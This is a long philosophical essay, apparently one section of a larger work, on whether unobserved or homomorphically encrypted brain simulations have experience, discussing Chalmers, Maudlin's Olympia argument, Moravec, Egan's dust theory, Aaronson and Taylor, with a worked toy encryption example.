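The robot has a separate chip for every neuron, whereas the computer in the sealed building has processors that work through numbers in a memory. Chalmers connects the two by replacing the neurons with tiny people, each doing one neuron's job. The people then take over one another's jobs, keeping written notes of each neuron's state, until a single person does all the work. That person resembles a processor, with the notes as its memory. Chalmers thinks the experience would continue as long as the notes still affected one another in the original pattern, though the experience wouldn't be the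 worker's own. Someone who accepted the chips could reasonably hesitate here, because billions of neurons in a brain act at the same time, while the worker handles them one after another. Chalmers concedes that his switch can't directly compare systems that run at very different speeds.

### A bronze statue that turns to gold

The best reply to the fading argument is Andreas Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025). He imagines admirers replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At first the statue is a bronze of Aristotle, and at the end it isn't. In between, it is unclear whether it still counts as a bronze, but it is never a bronze of somebody else.

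Suppose that seeing the basketball game is a certain pattern of activity across a whole brain. Partway through the replacements, it becomes unclear whether Joe's mixture of neurons and chips still counts as a brain, and so whether he has the vivid experience. But he never has a faded one, because the pattern never changes into the one for pale pink. So there is no stage at which he definitely has an experience and is wrong about it.

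This reply requires experience to have borderline cases, which Chalmers doubts. For people who insist on a sharp boundary, Mogensen suggests another comparison. If you write "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again, pressing more lightly each time, the words get fainter until there is no sentence, but the socks they describe stay just as bright. Joe's experience might likewise keep its bright colours until it ends.

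Mogensen also has to assume that the parts of an experience exist only as parts of the whole, so that the man could not lose his sight while keeping the rest. If each part depended on its own neurons, and the surgeons began with all the neurons that handle vision, the man would go blind but still hear the crowd, and he would be badly mistaken when he said he could see.

These assumptions are defensible, so someone who already thinks experience is brain activity can continue to think so. But Mogensen doesn't show that the chips would feel nothing. His opponents can still ask why a neuron's material should matter if its effects on every other neuron stay the same.

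### Moravec's computer in a dark corner

In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) arrives at a simulated person by similar steps. He begins with a brain in a vat whose nerves are connected to a simulated body in a simulated world. As parts of the brain fail, doctors replace them with simulations, until the patient survives entirely as a program. The program might run on a computer "in some dark corner", with no outward sign of the person's joys and pains.

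Moravec argues that how the program runs and how the computer stores its data would make no difference to the inhabitant, because the relationships inside the simulation would stay the same. The program could run quickly, slowly or with long pauses, and the computer could store its data as charges on chips or marks on a tape, in binary or in Roman numerals.

Moravec compares simulating people with forecasting the weather. One program calculates how pressure and temperature will change, and another turns the numbers into pictures of clouds. If the meteorologists turn off the pictures, the first program still calculates the next hour's weather. People need the pictures to learn anything from the forecast. But a simulation with conscious inhabitants contains its own observers, so Moravec concludes that they experience their lives whether or not anyone outside can watch.

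*Existence as Ascription* (Moravec, 1999) describes an experimenter who builds a simulated world with a conscious program in it, and a translating box for talking to the program. On the way home he is killed and the box is destroyed. The computer keeps running, though nobody suspects that anyone is inside. Later, people find his notes and build another box, and the program tells them a long story about its life in the meantime.

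The program is like a sleeper who dreams and describes the dream only after waking. Dennett might suspect that the program made up its memories when somebody plugged in the new box. Engineers could rule that out if the machine had kept a log of its steps, but they couldn't learn from the log whether those steps felt like anything.

### From the computer to the clock

Moravec then argues that the computer's activity is a simulation of that person because its states can be translated in some way into a recognisable form. Some translations are too slow to carry out today, but a faster computer or cleverer mathematics might make them practical. He sees no obvious cutoff, so he accepts every translation that is mathematically possible.

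A translation can be as simple as a table, like the pairings Putnam made for his rock. If a table pairs three ticks of a clock with a woman opening her front door, noticing rain and going back for an umbrella, the clock simulates her by Moravec's standard. He accepts that a rock holds a complete mind, given a large enough table. The clock is unnecessary, because a reader can go through the table at any pace.

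The simulation therefore needs neither the viewing program nor the process it displayed, which leaves nothing that could be the simulation. Moravec concludes that simulated worlds exist in the way Plato thought numbers do, whether or not anyone writes them down, and that a computer, robot, book or brain only gives us a view of them. On this theory, the simulated people in the sealed building would still have experiences after their computer broke down, or even if nobody had ever built it. Moravec accepts that running a simulation of people in agony is therefore not necessarily more wicked than writing a novel with unhappy characters.

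A reader can accept the dark corner without accepting the clock, because only the clock depends on its translation. The picture program is optional because the weather program has already calculated the weather. The clock calculates nothing about the woman. Whoever wrote the table had to work out, or make up, what she would do next, and the clock supplied only page numbers. If we changed the rain to snow in a real simulation, the computer would calculate how she responds, but the clock would keep ticking as before.

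Moravec replies that a book can respond to changes too, as some old textbooks did by sending readers to different pages depending on their answers. But the author, not the clock, has to work out every alternative added to the book. Moravec is right that there is no sharp line between a program that only draws pictures and a table that contains the whole story, but the two are still different.

### Dust

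The novelist Greg Egan had already explored a similar idea in *Permutation City* (1994). A character, Paul Durham, makes a Copy, a simulated version of himself, and has a computer produce its moments in the wrong order. The computer jumps ten seconds ahead and then fills in the gap backwards, but the Copy experiences an ordinary ten seconds. If the order doesn't matter, perhaps the moments needn't come from a computer. They might be scattered through the universe like dust, as Zuboff's neurons were, and still form a person, in which case the dust would contain every possible person.

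In *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers first published in 2007, Egan admits that the jump would almost certainly be impossible. To find the Copy's state after ten seconds, a computer has to calculate the states in between. By the time it produces them backwards, it has already gone through them forwards, and any experience could have happened then. Egan also agrees that the experiment proves nothing, because the Copy's final state, including its memory of ten ordinary seconds, doesn't depend on how the computer reached it.

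Some readers objected that states make up a conscious person only if they cause one another. Egan answers that in the dust theory, causation is just correlation between states. That is a poor account of causation. A falling barometer is correlated with a coming storm, but holding the needle still won't prevent the storm.

His own objection is that our world is too orderly. Suppose twenty features of a woman's surroundings could each obey a law or behave at random without preventing her from existing. Only one of the 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, has all twenty features orderly. If the dust contained every combination, nearly every observer would be surrounded by chaos. Since we are not, the theory is probably false.

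This argument assumes that every arrangement counts equally. Moravec thinks instead that we are most likely to find ourselves in the simplest world that could contain us, much as we come across the number 5 more often than a particular eleven-digit number. The LessWrong discussion *getting over dust theory* raises the possibility that orderly worlds contain more observers. Either idea could rescue the theory, but only by adding a rule about which arrangements matter.

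One suggestion in the same discussion is that we can ignore people made of dust because nobody can interact with them. That may be sensible in practice, but it can't show that they have no experiences, since nobody can interact with the woman in the tank either.

### Maudlin's lazy machine

Moravec removed the computer by translating it away. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, kept the machine and asked how little it could do and still be conscious. According to *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind*, a mailing-list post, Bruno Marchal had found a similar argument independently in 1988. Maudlin's argument concerns three claims:

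- **Running the right program on the right data is enough** for a particular experience, such as a toothache.
- **A system has an experience only if it is performing a non-trivial computation.**
- **What a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity in that period.** An object that never affects the system can't give it an experience or take one away.

A computational functionalist needs the first two, and the third seems obvious. Maudlin argues that they can't all be true.

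In Maudlin's full version of the story, Klara is a clockwork machine whose program produces a toothache. Its memory is a row of water troughs, in which a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. At each step the machine checks a trough, fills or empties it if necessary, changes its own internal state and moves to another trough. Maudlin rearranges the troughs so that, on one run, Klara visits them from left to right.

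Olympia does the same job with a moving arm, which empties the first trough, leaves the second alone, fills the third, and so on, just as Klara would have done on that run. But the arm's movements don't depend on the water in the troughs, so, like a recording, the arm alone performs no real computation.

To correct this, Maudlin adds a float to each trough and places a copy of Klara beside it. A block of wood jams the copy's gears in the state Klara would have reached by that step. If the water is at the wrong level when the arm arrives, the float moves and pulls a chain that frees the copy to take over, while another chain stops the arm. Olympia now responds correctly whatever the troughs contain, so she is running Klara's program. On the run in question, though, the water is always at the expected level, so no float moves and all the copies of Klara stay still.

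If running the program is enough for experience, Olympia has a toothache, and if experience requires a real computation, the arm working alone does not have one. The arm does exactly the same thing in both cases, and no other part does anything. So if experience depends only on activity, there must be a toothache in both cases or in neither.

Adding all those Klaras might make some physical difference to the arm, so Maudlin makes the change much smaller. He hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each Klara, touching nothing. If a float ever freed her, her gears would now jam on the metal, so Olympia no longer runs the program and should have no toothache. In another version, the chains slowly rust. They could still pull out the blocks on one run but would snap on the next, so the toothache should disappear between the two runs even though every moving part does the same thing both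 times.

### Whether parts that never act can matter

A pinball bounces off some pins and misses others. If we remove a few pins that the ball never touches and release it in the same way, it follows the same path for the same reasons. Removing the pins changes only what would have happened to a ball released differently. Maudlin thinks that experience, like the ball's path, is unaffected by removing parts that play no role in what happens.

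He applies the point to brains. Suppose researchers record every neuron in a woman's brain during two periods and find exactly the same firing. Between the recordings, a connection broke that played no part in either period. Someone who thinks unused connections matter must accept that she might have been conscious the first time and unconscious the second, which is very hard to believe. During any dream, many connections in the sleeper's brain presumably do nothing, and we wouldn't expect the dream in the tank to stop if one of them came loose.

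It is more reasonable to conclude that parts that never act don't determine whether there is an experience, because it is puzzling how a piece of metal that touches nothing could affect a toothache even slightly. One could reply that a single broken connection leaves most of the brain's organisation intact, while jamming every Klara destroys Olympia's, but the metal's effect would still be puzzling.

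A computational functionalist can accept this by adopting a stricter definition of computation. *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991) argues that Olympia isn't computing, because a computation's input has to be an active cause of what the machine does. The water level in a trough helps to put Klara into her next state, but it has no effect on where Olympia's arm goes or what it does. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, similarly accuses Maudlin of confusing an algorithm with the actual computations.

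Maudlin's own remedy is close to this. He thinks a theory of experience has to take account of the active causal connections between a system's parts, as well as how the system would respond to other inputs. He doubts that such a theory would still be purely computational, because a program's table of transitions doesn't specify what has to cause them. He doesn't object to the idea of a conscious brain made of silicon or water pipes, if its parts act on one another. His argument is therefore a weaker reason than it first appears to doubt that the simulated people in the sealed building have experiences, because the numbers in their computer do affect one another.

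### A recording left playing

Suppose the last engineer leaves two computers running in the sealed building. One simulates a woman with a toothache. The other plays back a recording of every state the first computer's memory went through during an earlier run. At each step, both memories contain the same numbers.

The live computer calculates each number from those at the step before. The second computer copies its numbers from a file, like the player that displayed four stored digits. If experience requires the parts of a system to affect one another, the second computer has none. Connecting it to a spare live computer that would take over if anything went wrong would only make it another Olympia.

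The engineer could also have set the live computer to return to its starting state and run the program again. The computer would then redo every calculation each time, and if the first run produced a toothache, so would every later one, in a woman with no memory of the earlier runs. A demonstration left looping for a thousand years might therefore contain a thousand years of pain or none, depending on whether the machine recalculated each loop or replayed a recording, even though the screen would show the same thing in both cases.

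Moravec treats live and recorded simulations as equivalent, pointing out that people can interact with either only through some interpretation that connects it to the outside world. But the two still work differently in the sealed building, where nobody is left to interact with them.

Real programs can mix the two. In *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, Regehr describes Hashlife, a method for running the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to their neighbours. Hashlife stores how patches of the grid developed and reuses the results, so it can skip many steps. Regehr asks whether creatures in the grid would notice. It seems they wouldn't, but if so, the computer might as well jump straight to the end of their world. Another method, Time Warp, lets parts of a simulation run ahead and returns them to an earlier state if a late message shows that they went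 wrong. A simulated person could be injured, go back to before the injury, and be injured again.

If experience depends on how the simulation's states arise, nobody experiences the moments that Hashlife skips, although the simulated creatures may later remember them. If Time Warp runs a moment twice, the creatures would experience it twice. These conclusions are strange but consistent, and they imply that two computers could give identical results while one contained much more experience than the other.

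Partial recordings are harder to judge. Suppose engineers take the live simulation of the woman and replace her simulated neurons, one at a time, with tracks from the file, until only the player remains. She says throughout that her tooth hurts. So her pain either stops suddenly when one neuron is replaced or fades while she still complains about it. Chalmers found both possibilities incredible.

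His principle doesn't cover this case, because a neuron that follows a track no longer responds to its neighbours, which changes the functional organisation. But his reasons for doubting that pain could fade unnoticed seem to apply here too. A functionalist can say that a woman who is half recording no longer forms proper judgements about her pain, or that it gradually becomes unclear whether the computation is still going on. The second answer is Mogensen's, with "computation" in place of "brain". Anyone who uses it to deny that recordings have experience can't consistently object to others using it to deny that chips do.

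### What a defender has to add

Someone who thinks the unwatched simulation has experience, but that rocks don't, needs more than the existence of a translation. She needs conditions that the computer meets and the rock, the clock, the dust and the recording don't. Chalmers's definition of implementation already requires separate parts of the machine to stand for separate parts of the computation. Maudlin's argument is a reason to require also that these parts actually produce one another's states during the run.

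She also needs the pairing between machine and simulated brain to stay the same from one step to the next, or the problem of Moravec's table returns. But requiring the pairing never to change would be too strict, because computers often move data around in memory. When a computer moves the number for a neuron, it records the new address and uses that record to find the number again. The pairing can follow the data as long as the machine itself keeps track of the moves. A rock contains no record of which atoms are supposed to stand for which neuron.

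None of these conditions requires a viewer or an interpreter, and the brain in the tank meets all of them. We also need them to explain what is wrong with Zuboff's scattered brain, so they aren't tricks for excluding rocks.

How finely to divide the machine remains somewhat arbitrary. Kanai and Ma answer Maudlin by requiring that the parts responsible for a system's possible responses also help produce its present state. (They describe Olympia's arm as the idle part, but in Maudlin's design the arm moves and the copies of Klara are idle, so their point has to apply to the copies.) In their two-digit machine, the digit y meets this condition because the machine reads and rewrites y at every step, and a different y would have changed the next step.

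That works if we count digits as the parts. But the circuit that calculates x ⊕ u contains many transistors, and some of them stay off for certain combinations of inputs. If a transistor stays off for the whole run, removing it changes nothing, just as with the pins the ball never touched. So the same machine can have no idle parts at the level of digits but several at the level of transistors. Kanai and Ma leave open which level matters, and allow that a system might be conscious at more than one.

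A defender who sides with Maudlin can say that the idle transistor never mattered, so she doesn't have to choose a level to deal with it. But engineers could then remove every transistor that a particular run didn't need. The stripped machine would respond wrongly to almost any other input, yet she would have to say that on this run it had the same toothache as the complete one. This is odd, but easier to accept than a toothache in Olympia's arm, because the remaining transistors still switch one another, whereas the water doesn't affect how the arm moves.

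She also has to give up the simplest form of computational functionalism, because Klara and Olympia run the same program and, on her view, only Klara has the toothache. To find out whether anyone in the sealed building is in pain, one would have to know both which program the computer was running and how it arrived at each number.

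## Simulated minds that nobody could decode, 2009 to 2025

Someone investigating the computer in the sealed building might know which program it is running, trace how it calculated every number, and still have no idea whether the simulated woman's tooth hurts. This could happen if the engineers had used homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on scrambled data without unscrambling it. Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos suggested in 1978 that a computer might do any calculation this way, but they couldn't find a secure method. The cryptographer Craig Gentry found the first one in 2009.

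### Calculating with hidden numbers

Gentry's first scheme used lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Gentry, in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, explains a simpler version that needs only whole numbers. Suppose an engineer's secret key is 101. To hide a bit m, which is 0 or 1, she picks two whole numbers at random, r and q, and calculates:

c = m + 2r + 101q

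She wants to hide two 1s. For one of them she picks r = 3 and q = 5, which gives 1 + 6 + 505 = 512. For the other she picks r = 2 and q = 7, which gives 1 + 4 + 707 = 712. To recover a bit, she divides by 101 and looks at the remainder. The bit is 1 if the remainder is odd and 0 if it is even. The remainders are 7 for 512 and 5 for 712, so both bits are 1.

Now she gives 512 and 712 to a worker who doesn't know the key, and asks him to add them and multiply them:

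512 + 712 = 1,224, which leaves 12 on division by 101, and 12 leaves 0 on division by 2

512 × 712 = 364,544, which leaves 35 on division by 101, and 35 leaves 1 on division by 2

The sum hides the "exclusive or" of the two bits, which is 0 because they are the same. The product hides their AND, which is 1 because both are 1. The worker calculates both without learning either bit. Engineers can build any digital circuit from these two operations and a constant 1, so a computer could run a whole brain simulation on numbers like these.

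Gentry calls the remainders 7 and 5 noise, and multiplication makes noise grow quickly. If the worker multiplies 364,544 by 712, the noise becomes 35 × 5 = 175. That is more than 101, so the engineer finds a remainder of 74 and reads the bit as 0, although 1 AND 1 AND 1 is 1. Gentry's remedy, which requires some changes to this scheme, is "bootstrapping". Before the noise gets too large, the computer runs the decryption procedure on encrypted copies of the number and the key. This produces a new encryption of the same bit, with less noise.

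The toy scheme isn't secure because its key is so short. A laptop could try every number up to a million in moments, and after enough samples 101 would stand out because it always leaves unusually small remainders. A longer key wouldn't help without the noise. If the engineer sent 505 and 707, exact multiples of the key, anyone could find 101 with Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor. With noise and much longer numbers, nobody knows a fast way to find the key. Gentry's sample settings include a key of 10,000 binary digits for a security level of 100.

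Since 512 and 712 both hide a 1, a spy can't tell when the same bit occurs twice. But the scheme hides only data, so a spy could still see that the circuit simulates a brain unless the engineers also encrypted the program, which Gentry's method allows.

### Aaronson's encrypted brain

In his 2014 talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a case that his former student Andy Drucker invented. A computer runs an encrypted simulation of your brain, and somebody hides the only copy of the decryption key in another galaxy. To everyone in our galaxy, the computer seems to shuffle gibberish. Aaronson asked whether it would be silently producing your consciousness. In later versions, somebody destroys the key.

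Aaronson suggested that a conscious system must continually amplify tiny random fluctuations into lasting, large-scale records, through a process that nobody could reverse even in principle. He offered this as a necessary condition for consciousness, not a full account of it.

On Aaronson's proposal, a brain simulation on an ordinary computer has no experience, whether or not anyone encrypts it, because the computer has a "clean digital abstraction layer". This means someone could copy the computer's digital state without damaging it and then predict very accurately what it would do, treating any quantum randomness as noise from outside. If engineers built a machine that amplified quantum fluctuations in the way the proposal requires, the fluctuations would probably not be encrypted and would leak information about the simulated person, so perhaps no simulated mind could be both conscious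 and perfectly hidden.

Whether the woman in the tank meets the condition depends on whether brains have a clean digital abstraction layer, which Aaronson considers an open question. If they don't, her brain could meet the condition whether she is dreaming or awake.

Aaronson said that he had no convincing independent argument for the condition. Its appeal was that it would resolve many puzzles at once. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the talk pointed out a strange consequence. Suppose a quantum computer simulates a woman and a room that absorbs her waste heat. After a while, a random quantum event determines whether the heat escapes into space for good or the computer runs everything backwards to the start. Aaronson's condition implies that she was conscious if the heat escapes but not if the computer reverses, even though the events up to that point are the same in both cases.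 Aaronson accepted that one might have to look billions of years ahead to know whether something was conscious.

The commenter proposed that it should be enough for a process to be irreversible locally while it lasts. This removes the dependence on the distant future but makes it harder to exclude ordinary computers, which constantly give off heat that nobody collects.

In the same discussion, a commenter imagined two encrypted programs of the same design, Alice and Charlie, both working on whether they are conscious. Charlie's user decrypts a convincing proof that he is. Alice's user gets water on the key and can no longer read anything she produces. The commenter concluded that Alice had lost only the ability to prove that she was conscious. This is plausible if Charlie is conscious, but it doesn't show that an encrypted program can be conscious.

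### From a plain simulation to an encrypted one

Jessica Taylor, who posts as jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, tried to supply the missing steps. The argument begins with six assumptions:

1. There is a complete true physics, and the universe is in one of the physical states it allows.
2. Minds really have mental states. Taylor is mainly concerned with beliefs, such as a person's belief that there is a wall behind her.
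3. Physics and mind are both aspects of one reality, so the state of reality determines both.
4. Each physical state that can occur comes with exactly one mental state. There is therefore a function h from physical states to mental states, though calculating it may take impossibly long.
5. An ordinary digital computer can be conscious if it runs the right program, such as a simulation of a brain.
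6. Some homomorphic encryption is too strong for any physically possible computer to break in a reasonable time.

The encryption in the last assumption has to resist quantum computers. Gentry's 2009 scheme with its usual structure does not, according to the cr.yp.to blog (2026). However, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that the quantum attack Anthropic published in November 2026 does not weaken unstructured lattices.

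Taylor then supposes that engineers encrypt a conscious simulation and keep the key beside the computer. A company might do this to simulated employees, hoping to get their work without anyone experiencing doing it. When the company decrypts the results, it finds everything the unencrypted simulation would have produced, possibly including papers about consciousness. Taylor thinks the company would be getting something from nothing if nobody had been conscious along the way. Encryption seems to be just another layer of software, and computers already run programs through several.

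Matching output is weak evidence by itself, because Dennett's Hubert produced the same output as the brain whether or not it felt anything. What happens inside the machine is better evidence. Gentry excludes a sham method in which the worker returns the encrypted inputs with a note of the calculation he was given, and the engineer decrypts them and does the calculation herself. In genuine homomorphic encryption, decrypting the answer takes no longer than decrypting an input, however complicated the calculation was, so the machine must have done the work. Moravec's clock was like the sham, because whoever wrote its table had to do all the work.

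A functionalist could still hesitate. Ma and Kanai look for groupings that appear in a machine's own responses, as when a gate treats 2.0 and 2.1 volts alike. But the encrypted computer produces different numbers from 512 and 712, and only someone with the key can tell that those numbers hide the same bit. Still, as long as the noise stays small, the hidden bit in each result depends only on the hidden input bits. Changing a hidden 1 to a 0 would change the hidden results just as it would in the plain simulation. If experience depends on these relationships, it shouldn't matter that they are hard to see.

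### Moving and destroying the key

Next, Taylor moves the key one centimetre farther from the computer. It's hard to believe that this could end anyone's experience, or that moving the key back could restore it. Taylor repeats the step until the key is a light year away. Finally, somebody destroys it. If the encrypted person's experience stopped then, it would depend on a distant event that changed nothing in the computer. And if somebody later guessed the key, the experience would presumably have to start again.

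Like the pins that Maudlin's pinball never touches, the key plays no part in the computer's calculations, even when it is on the next desk, so there is little reason to think that its location or existence matters. Someone who doubts that an encrypted simulation is conscious when the key is far away therefore has no good reason to accept that it is conscious when the key is nearby. She should reject either the encryption step or the idea of digital consciousness.

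However, only the secret key can be destroyed if the calculation is to continue. As a commenter on Aaronson's talk pointed out, known methods need public information about the key, and for bootstrapping they also need an encrypted copy of the secret key. This information remains after the secret key is destroyed, so someone with unlimited time could in principle use it to test every possible secret key until she found the right one.

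Computer scientists call a calculation efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Trying every key isn't efficient, because each extra binary digit doubles the number of keys. A key of only 300 binary digits has 2³⁰⁰ possible values, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

So a being who knew the position of every particle, and had the best computer that physics allows, couldn't work out in any reasonable time whether the encrypted woman had a toothache, though she would know immediately. She might also know the secret key, if somebody had written it on a simulated wall. Taylor says that mind exceeds physics "epistemically", meaning that the encrypted mind knows something that nobody could efficiently work out from the physical facts.

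The being might get around this by looking at the past, when somebody generated the key. Taylor answers that a person's present experience can't depend directly on the distant past, only on traces that remain. It is also possible, though extremely unlikely, that nobody ever made a key, because the computer started from random numbers that happened to encode an encrypted mind.

### Taylor's three options

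Taylor then asks whether a being who knew all of reality, and not only physics, could work out the woman's mental states efficiently. There are three possible answers:

- **No.** Even complete knowledge of reality and all the computing power in it wouldn't be enough. The woman's experience would be like a mathematical fact that is very hard to calculate, although she is having it now.
- **Yes, because reality has more computing power than physics.** Our universe might, for example, be a simulation in another universe with faster kinds of computer. We could similarly use quantum computers to read messages that creatures in a simulated world had encrypted with a method such as RSA.
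- **Yes, because reality contains more information than physics.** Facts about minds might be part of reality alongside facts about particles. Taylor compares this loosely to Hashlife's stored patches of grid.

Taylor finds the first option the least intuitive and thinks the second has the fewest conceptual problems. Either of the last two would make strict physicalism false, since reality would include something beyond physics. Taylor tentatively accepts that one of those two is true, but also writes, "Honestly, I don't know what to think at this point."

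Several people objected in the comments on the post. J Bostock found the first option the most intuitive, and saw no reason why knowing the physical state of a brain should let someone work out its contents efficiently. Another commenter gave the example of a rainbow. Even a being who knew the state of every particle of air and light might have no efficient way to calculate exactly how the rainbow looks to someone, but the physical state still fixes how it looks, and nobody concludes that its appearance is beyond physics.

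Taylor replied that the rainbow may not be hard in the relevant sense. A detailed scan of a small animal would be difficult to interpret, but not in the way a good code is difficult to break. That seems right about rainbows, but it doesn't answer the main point of the objection. By Taylor's own fourth assumption, the physical state of the encrypted computer determines what the woman experiences, whether or not anyone else can work it out quickly.

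Taylor's reason for connecting the two was that when we see the result of a long calculation, such as a newly mined bitcoin, we assume that the calculation happened somewhere. By the same reasoning, if the woman's experience is hard to calculate from physics, that calculation should happen somewhere too. The best answer is that it doesn't need to happen, because the computer has already simulated her and only an outsider would need to break the code. As one commenter put it, the mind already has its own computing power, and requiring more to make its experiences real "looks extraneous".

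Adele Lopez suggested leaving consciousness out and considering a simulated robot that detects its surroundings. If engineers encrypted the robot, its sensor readings would be as hard to recover as the woman's toothache. The same is true of an encrypted payroll, which hardly anyone would consider a reason to give up physicalism. Taylor agreed that encrypted facts of every kind exceed physics in this sense, but said it is easier to deny that an ordinary encrypted fact is really there than to deny that someone has an experience. This distinction is fair, but it means that the problem comes from the reality of experience, which philosophers already found hard to explain in physical terms, and that encryption adds little to it.

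Another commenter pointed out that an observer might not need the secret key. She could use the public key to encrypt a simulation of herself and let it examine the woman's states from inside the encrypted calculation. If encrypted minds are conscious, the copy would see whether the woman was in pain, but it couldn't tell anybody outside because its report would be encrypted too. The commenter later doubted that an observer could always recover the public key from what the computer needed to keep running.

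### Two people in one set of numbers

Encryption can also make it unclear which experience a computer is simulating. Wegloop and Vach, in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, simplify Gentry's scheme by leaving out the random noise, so that each number decrypts to its remainder when divided by the key. They then choose numbers that decrypt to bits with either of two keys. For example, 15, 6, 10 and 16 decrypt to 0, 0, 1, 1 with the key 3 and to 0, 1, 0, 1 with the key 5.

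Wegloop and Vach apply this to a program that simulates a man watching a screen. With larger keys and suitable numbers, a single run could decrypt under one key to the man hearing someone ask his name, and under another to the man watching a cat play with yarn. If a simulation that behaves like a person must have that person's experience, the same run must have both experiences. They conclude that nobody can simulate a particular conscious experience on a computer.

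They consider the reply that the run produces both experiences, and reject it because they think it would imply that shaken boxes of sand have experiences too. But the computer differs from the sand because someone deliberately encoded both inputs in the numbers, and the computer worked out both results. It could do this because one whole number can have separate remainders when divided by 3 and by 5. With the sand, someone would choose which grains to count after seeing where they had moved, as with Putnam's rock. A functionalist can therefore accept two subjects in the computer and none in the sand.

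They also say that their scheme isn't secure. Taylor thinks that with a strong scheme, almost every wrong key would produce only noise, so an encrypted computer wouldn't contain a different person for every key someone might try.

### Nobody looks, nobody can decode, no decoding exists

Three computers might still be running in the sealed building after the last human dies. The first simulates the woman without encryption, so a patient visitor could work out what was happening to her. The second runs the same simulation encrypted, and the secret key is gone. The third passes random numbers through a circuit unrelated to a brain. Someone could write a table pairing one stretch of its activity with the woman's day, but no rule would correctly match her responses to every change in its memory.

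If experience depends on how the parts of a computation affect one another, the plain and encrypted computers both contain the woman's experience, and the one with random numbers doesn't. A functionalist who says this must accept that the causal pattern is enough even if nobody ever discovers it. The functionalist can't argue that a visitor could discover what the computer does, as with an abandoned calculator, because that isn't feasible when the computer is encrypted.

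Other views treat all three computers alike. If experience requires living tissue, none of them has any. Aaronson's condition also rules out experience in all three if they are ordinary digital machines. Searle and Lerchner would say that the program gives none of them any experience. Moravec accepts every mathematically possible translation, so on his view all three have experience, and the woman's experience belongs to the random numbers as much as to the simulation.

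Someone could separate the plain computer from the encrypted one by holding that a machine computes only if a person could feasibly interpret it. On this view, the plain computer would keep computing after the last human died, since a visitor could still decode it, but the encrypted one would stop when the last copy of the key burned. A fire in another city would end the woman's toothache, and the pain would return if somebody invented a fast way to break the code, although nothing in her computer had changed either time.

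A commenter on Aaronson's talk proposed instead that an encrypted mind is conscious but counts for exponentially less as its key gets longer. With a 300-digit key, the woman's toothache would count for about 1/2³⁰⁰ as much as an unencrypted one. This view would benefit the company with simulated employees, but the encrypted woman would still go through every thought that the unencrypted one did, including that her tooth hurt badly.

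Brains are easier to decode than a well-encrypted simulation, even though nobody fully understands how they work. Dream researchers can match sleepers' reports with brain activity that recurs, but good encryption prevents this by hiding the reports and disguising every repetition. Still, people dreamt of faces long before anyone could detect it in a recording, and those dreams were already experiences.

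## What theories of consciousness say about both cases

People with different theories of what experience depends on could agree on every physical fact about the tank and the sealed building and still disagree about whether anyone there is having an experience. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sorts these theories by the facts one would need to know to tell whether a system has experience. Some theories require knowing only how the system behaves or what it computes. Others require knowing how its parts physically affect one another, how it works as an organism, or how that organism interacts with its surroundings.

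The woman in the tank can't do anything, so her behaviour gives no evidence about whether she has experience. A theory can apply to her case only if it is about what happens inside her brain or how her brain is connected to its surroundings.

### Broadcasting and self-monitoring

According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised areas that work largely on their own, and information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of them at once. If the sleeping woman's brain broadcasts the dreamt street, she can be afraid of it, remember it for a moment or decide to turn back.

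Bayne and colleagues explain that, on this view, an isolated brain would be conscious only if activity suddenly "ignited" across a wide network that included frontal and parietal areas, or something that did the same job. Ignition doesn't involve the lungs or muscles, so a pump could replace the body as long as it could still occur in the brain.

Even ordinary dreams raise a difficulty for the theory. Siclari and colleagues compared sleepers who reported dreams with sleepers who didn't, and found the clearest difference in brain activity at the back of the cortex. If people can dream with little involvement from frontal areas, the theory's defenders have to say either that something else did the broadcasting or that those dreams weren't experiences.

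Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious only if its owner also represents herself as being in it, so someone whose brain registers a street without representing that she sees it has no experience of the street. A dreamer can meet this condition without being lucid, because she can represent herself as seeing a street without realising that she is asleep. Bayne and colleagues conclude that, on these theories, an isolated brain is conscious exactly when its system for producing such representations is active.

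Most defenders of both theories care about what the brain does, not what it is made of, so they have no general objection to a conscious computer. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI*, it seems possible to build on conventional machines the features of a workspace, such as gates that select information for wider distribution. *AI and Consciousness* describes a 2017 article in which the workspace theorist Stanislas Dehaene, the leading higher-order theorist Hakwan Lau and a third colleague argued that self-driving cars could be conscious after a few straightforward changes.

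A faithful simulation of the woman's brain would broadcast and monitor its own states as her brain does, so on these theories it should have her experiences. The broadcast goes to other processes in the same system, which would still receive it after the last human died.

### Measuring how a system affects itself

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, separates the two cases most sharply. Its defenders start from features that they think every experience has, and ask what a physical system must be like to account for them. One feature is that an experience exists for its own subject, without reference to anyone outside. If its defenders are right, no experience could need a viewer or an interpreter. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) adds that every experience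 is specific, unified, definite and structured.

The theory identifies experience with a system's causal power over itself. Imagine two lamps, A and B, wired so that at every step each takes the state the other has just had. If A is on and B is off, then at the next step A will be off and B on. Now cut the wire from A to B and let a coin toss decide what B does. The probability of that next state falls from 1 to ½. In a simplified version of the theory's calculation, the loss is:

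log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit

Cutting the other wire also loses 1 bit, and cutting both loses 2 bits. The system's integrated information, written φs, is the loss from the least damaging cut, here 1 bit. If each lamp only copied itself, we could separate them without losing anything, so φs would be 0. It would also be 0 if A affected B but B never affected A, because there would be no return wire to cut. The full calculation also depends on how well the present state specifies the one before it.

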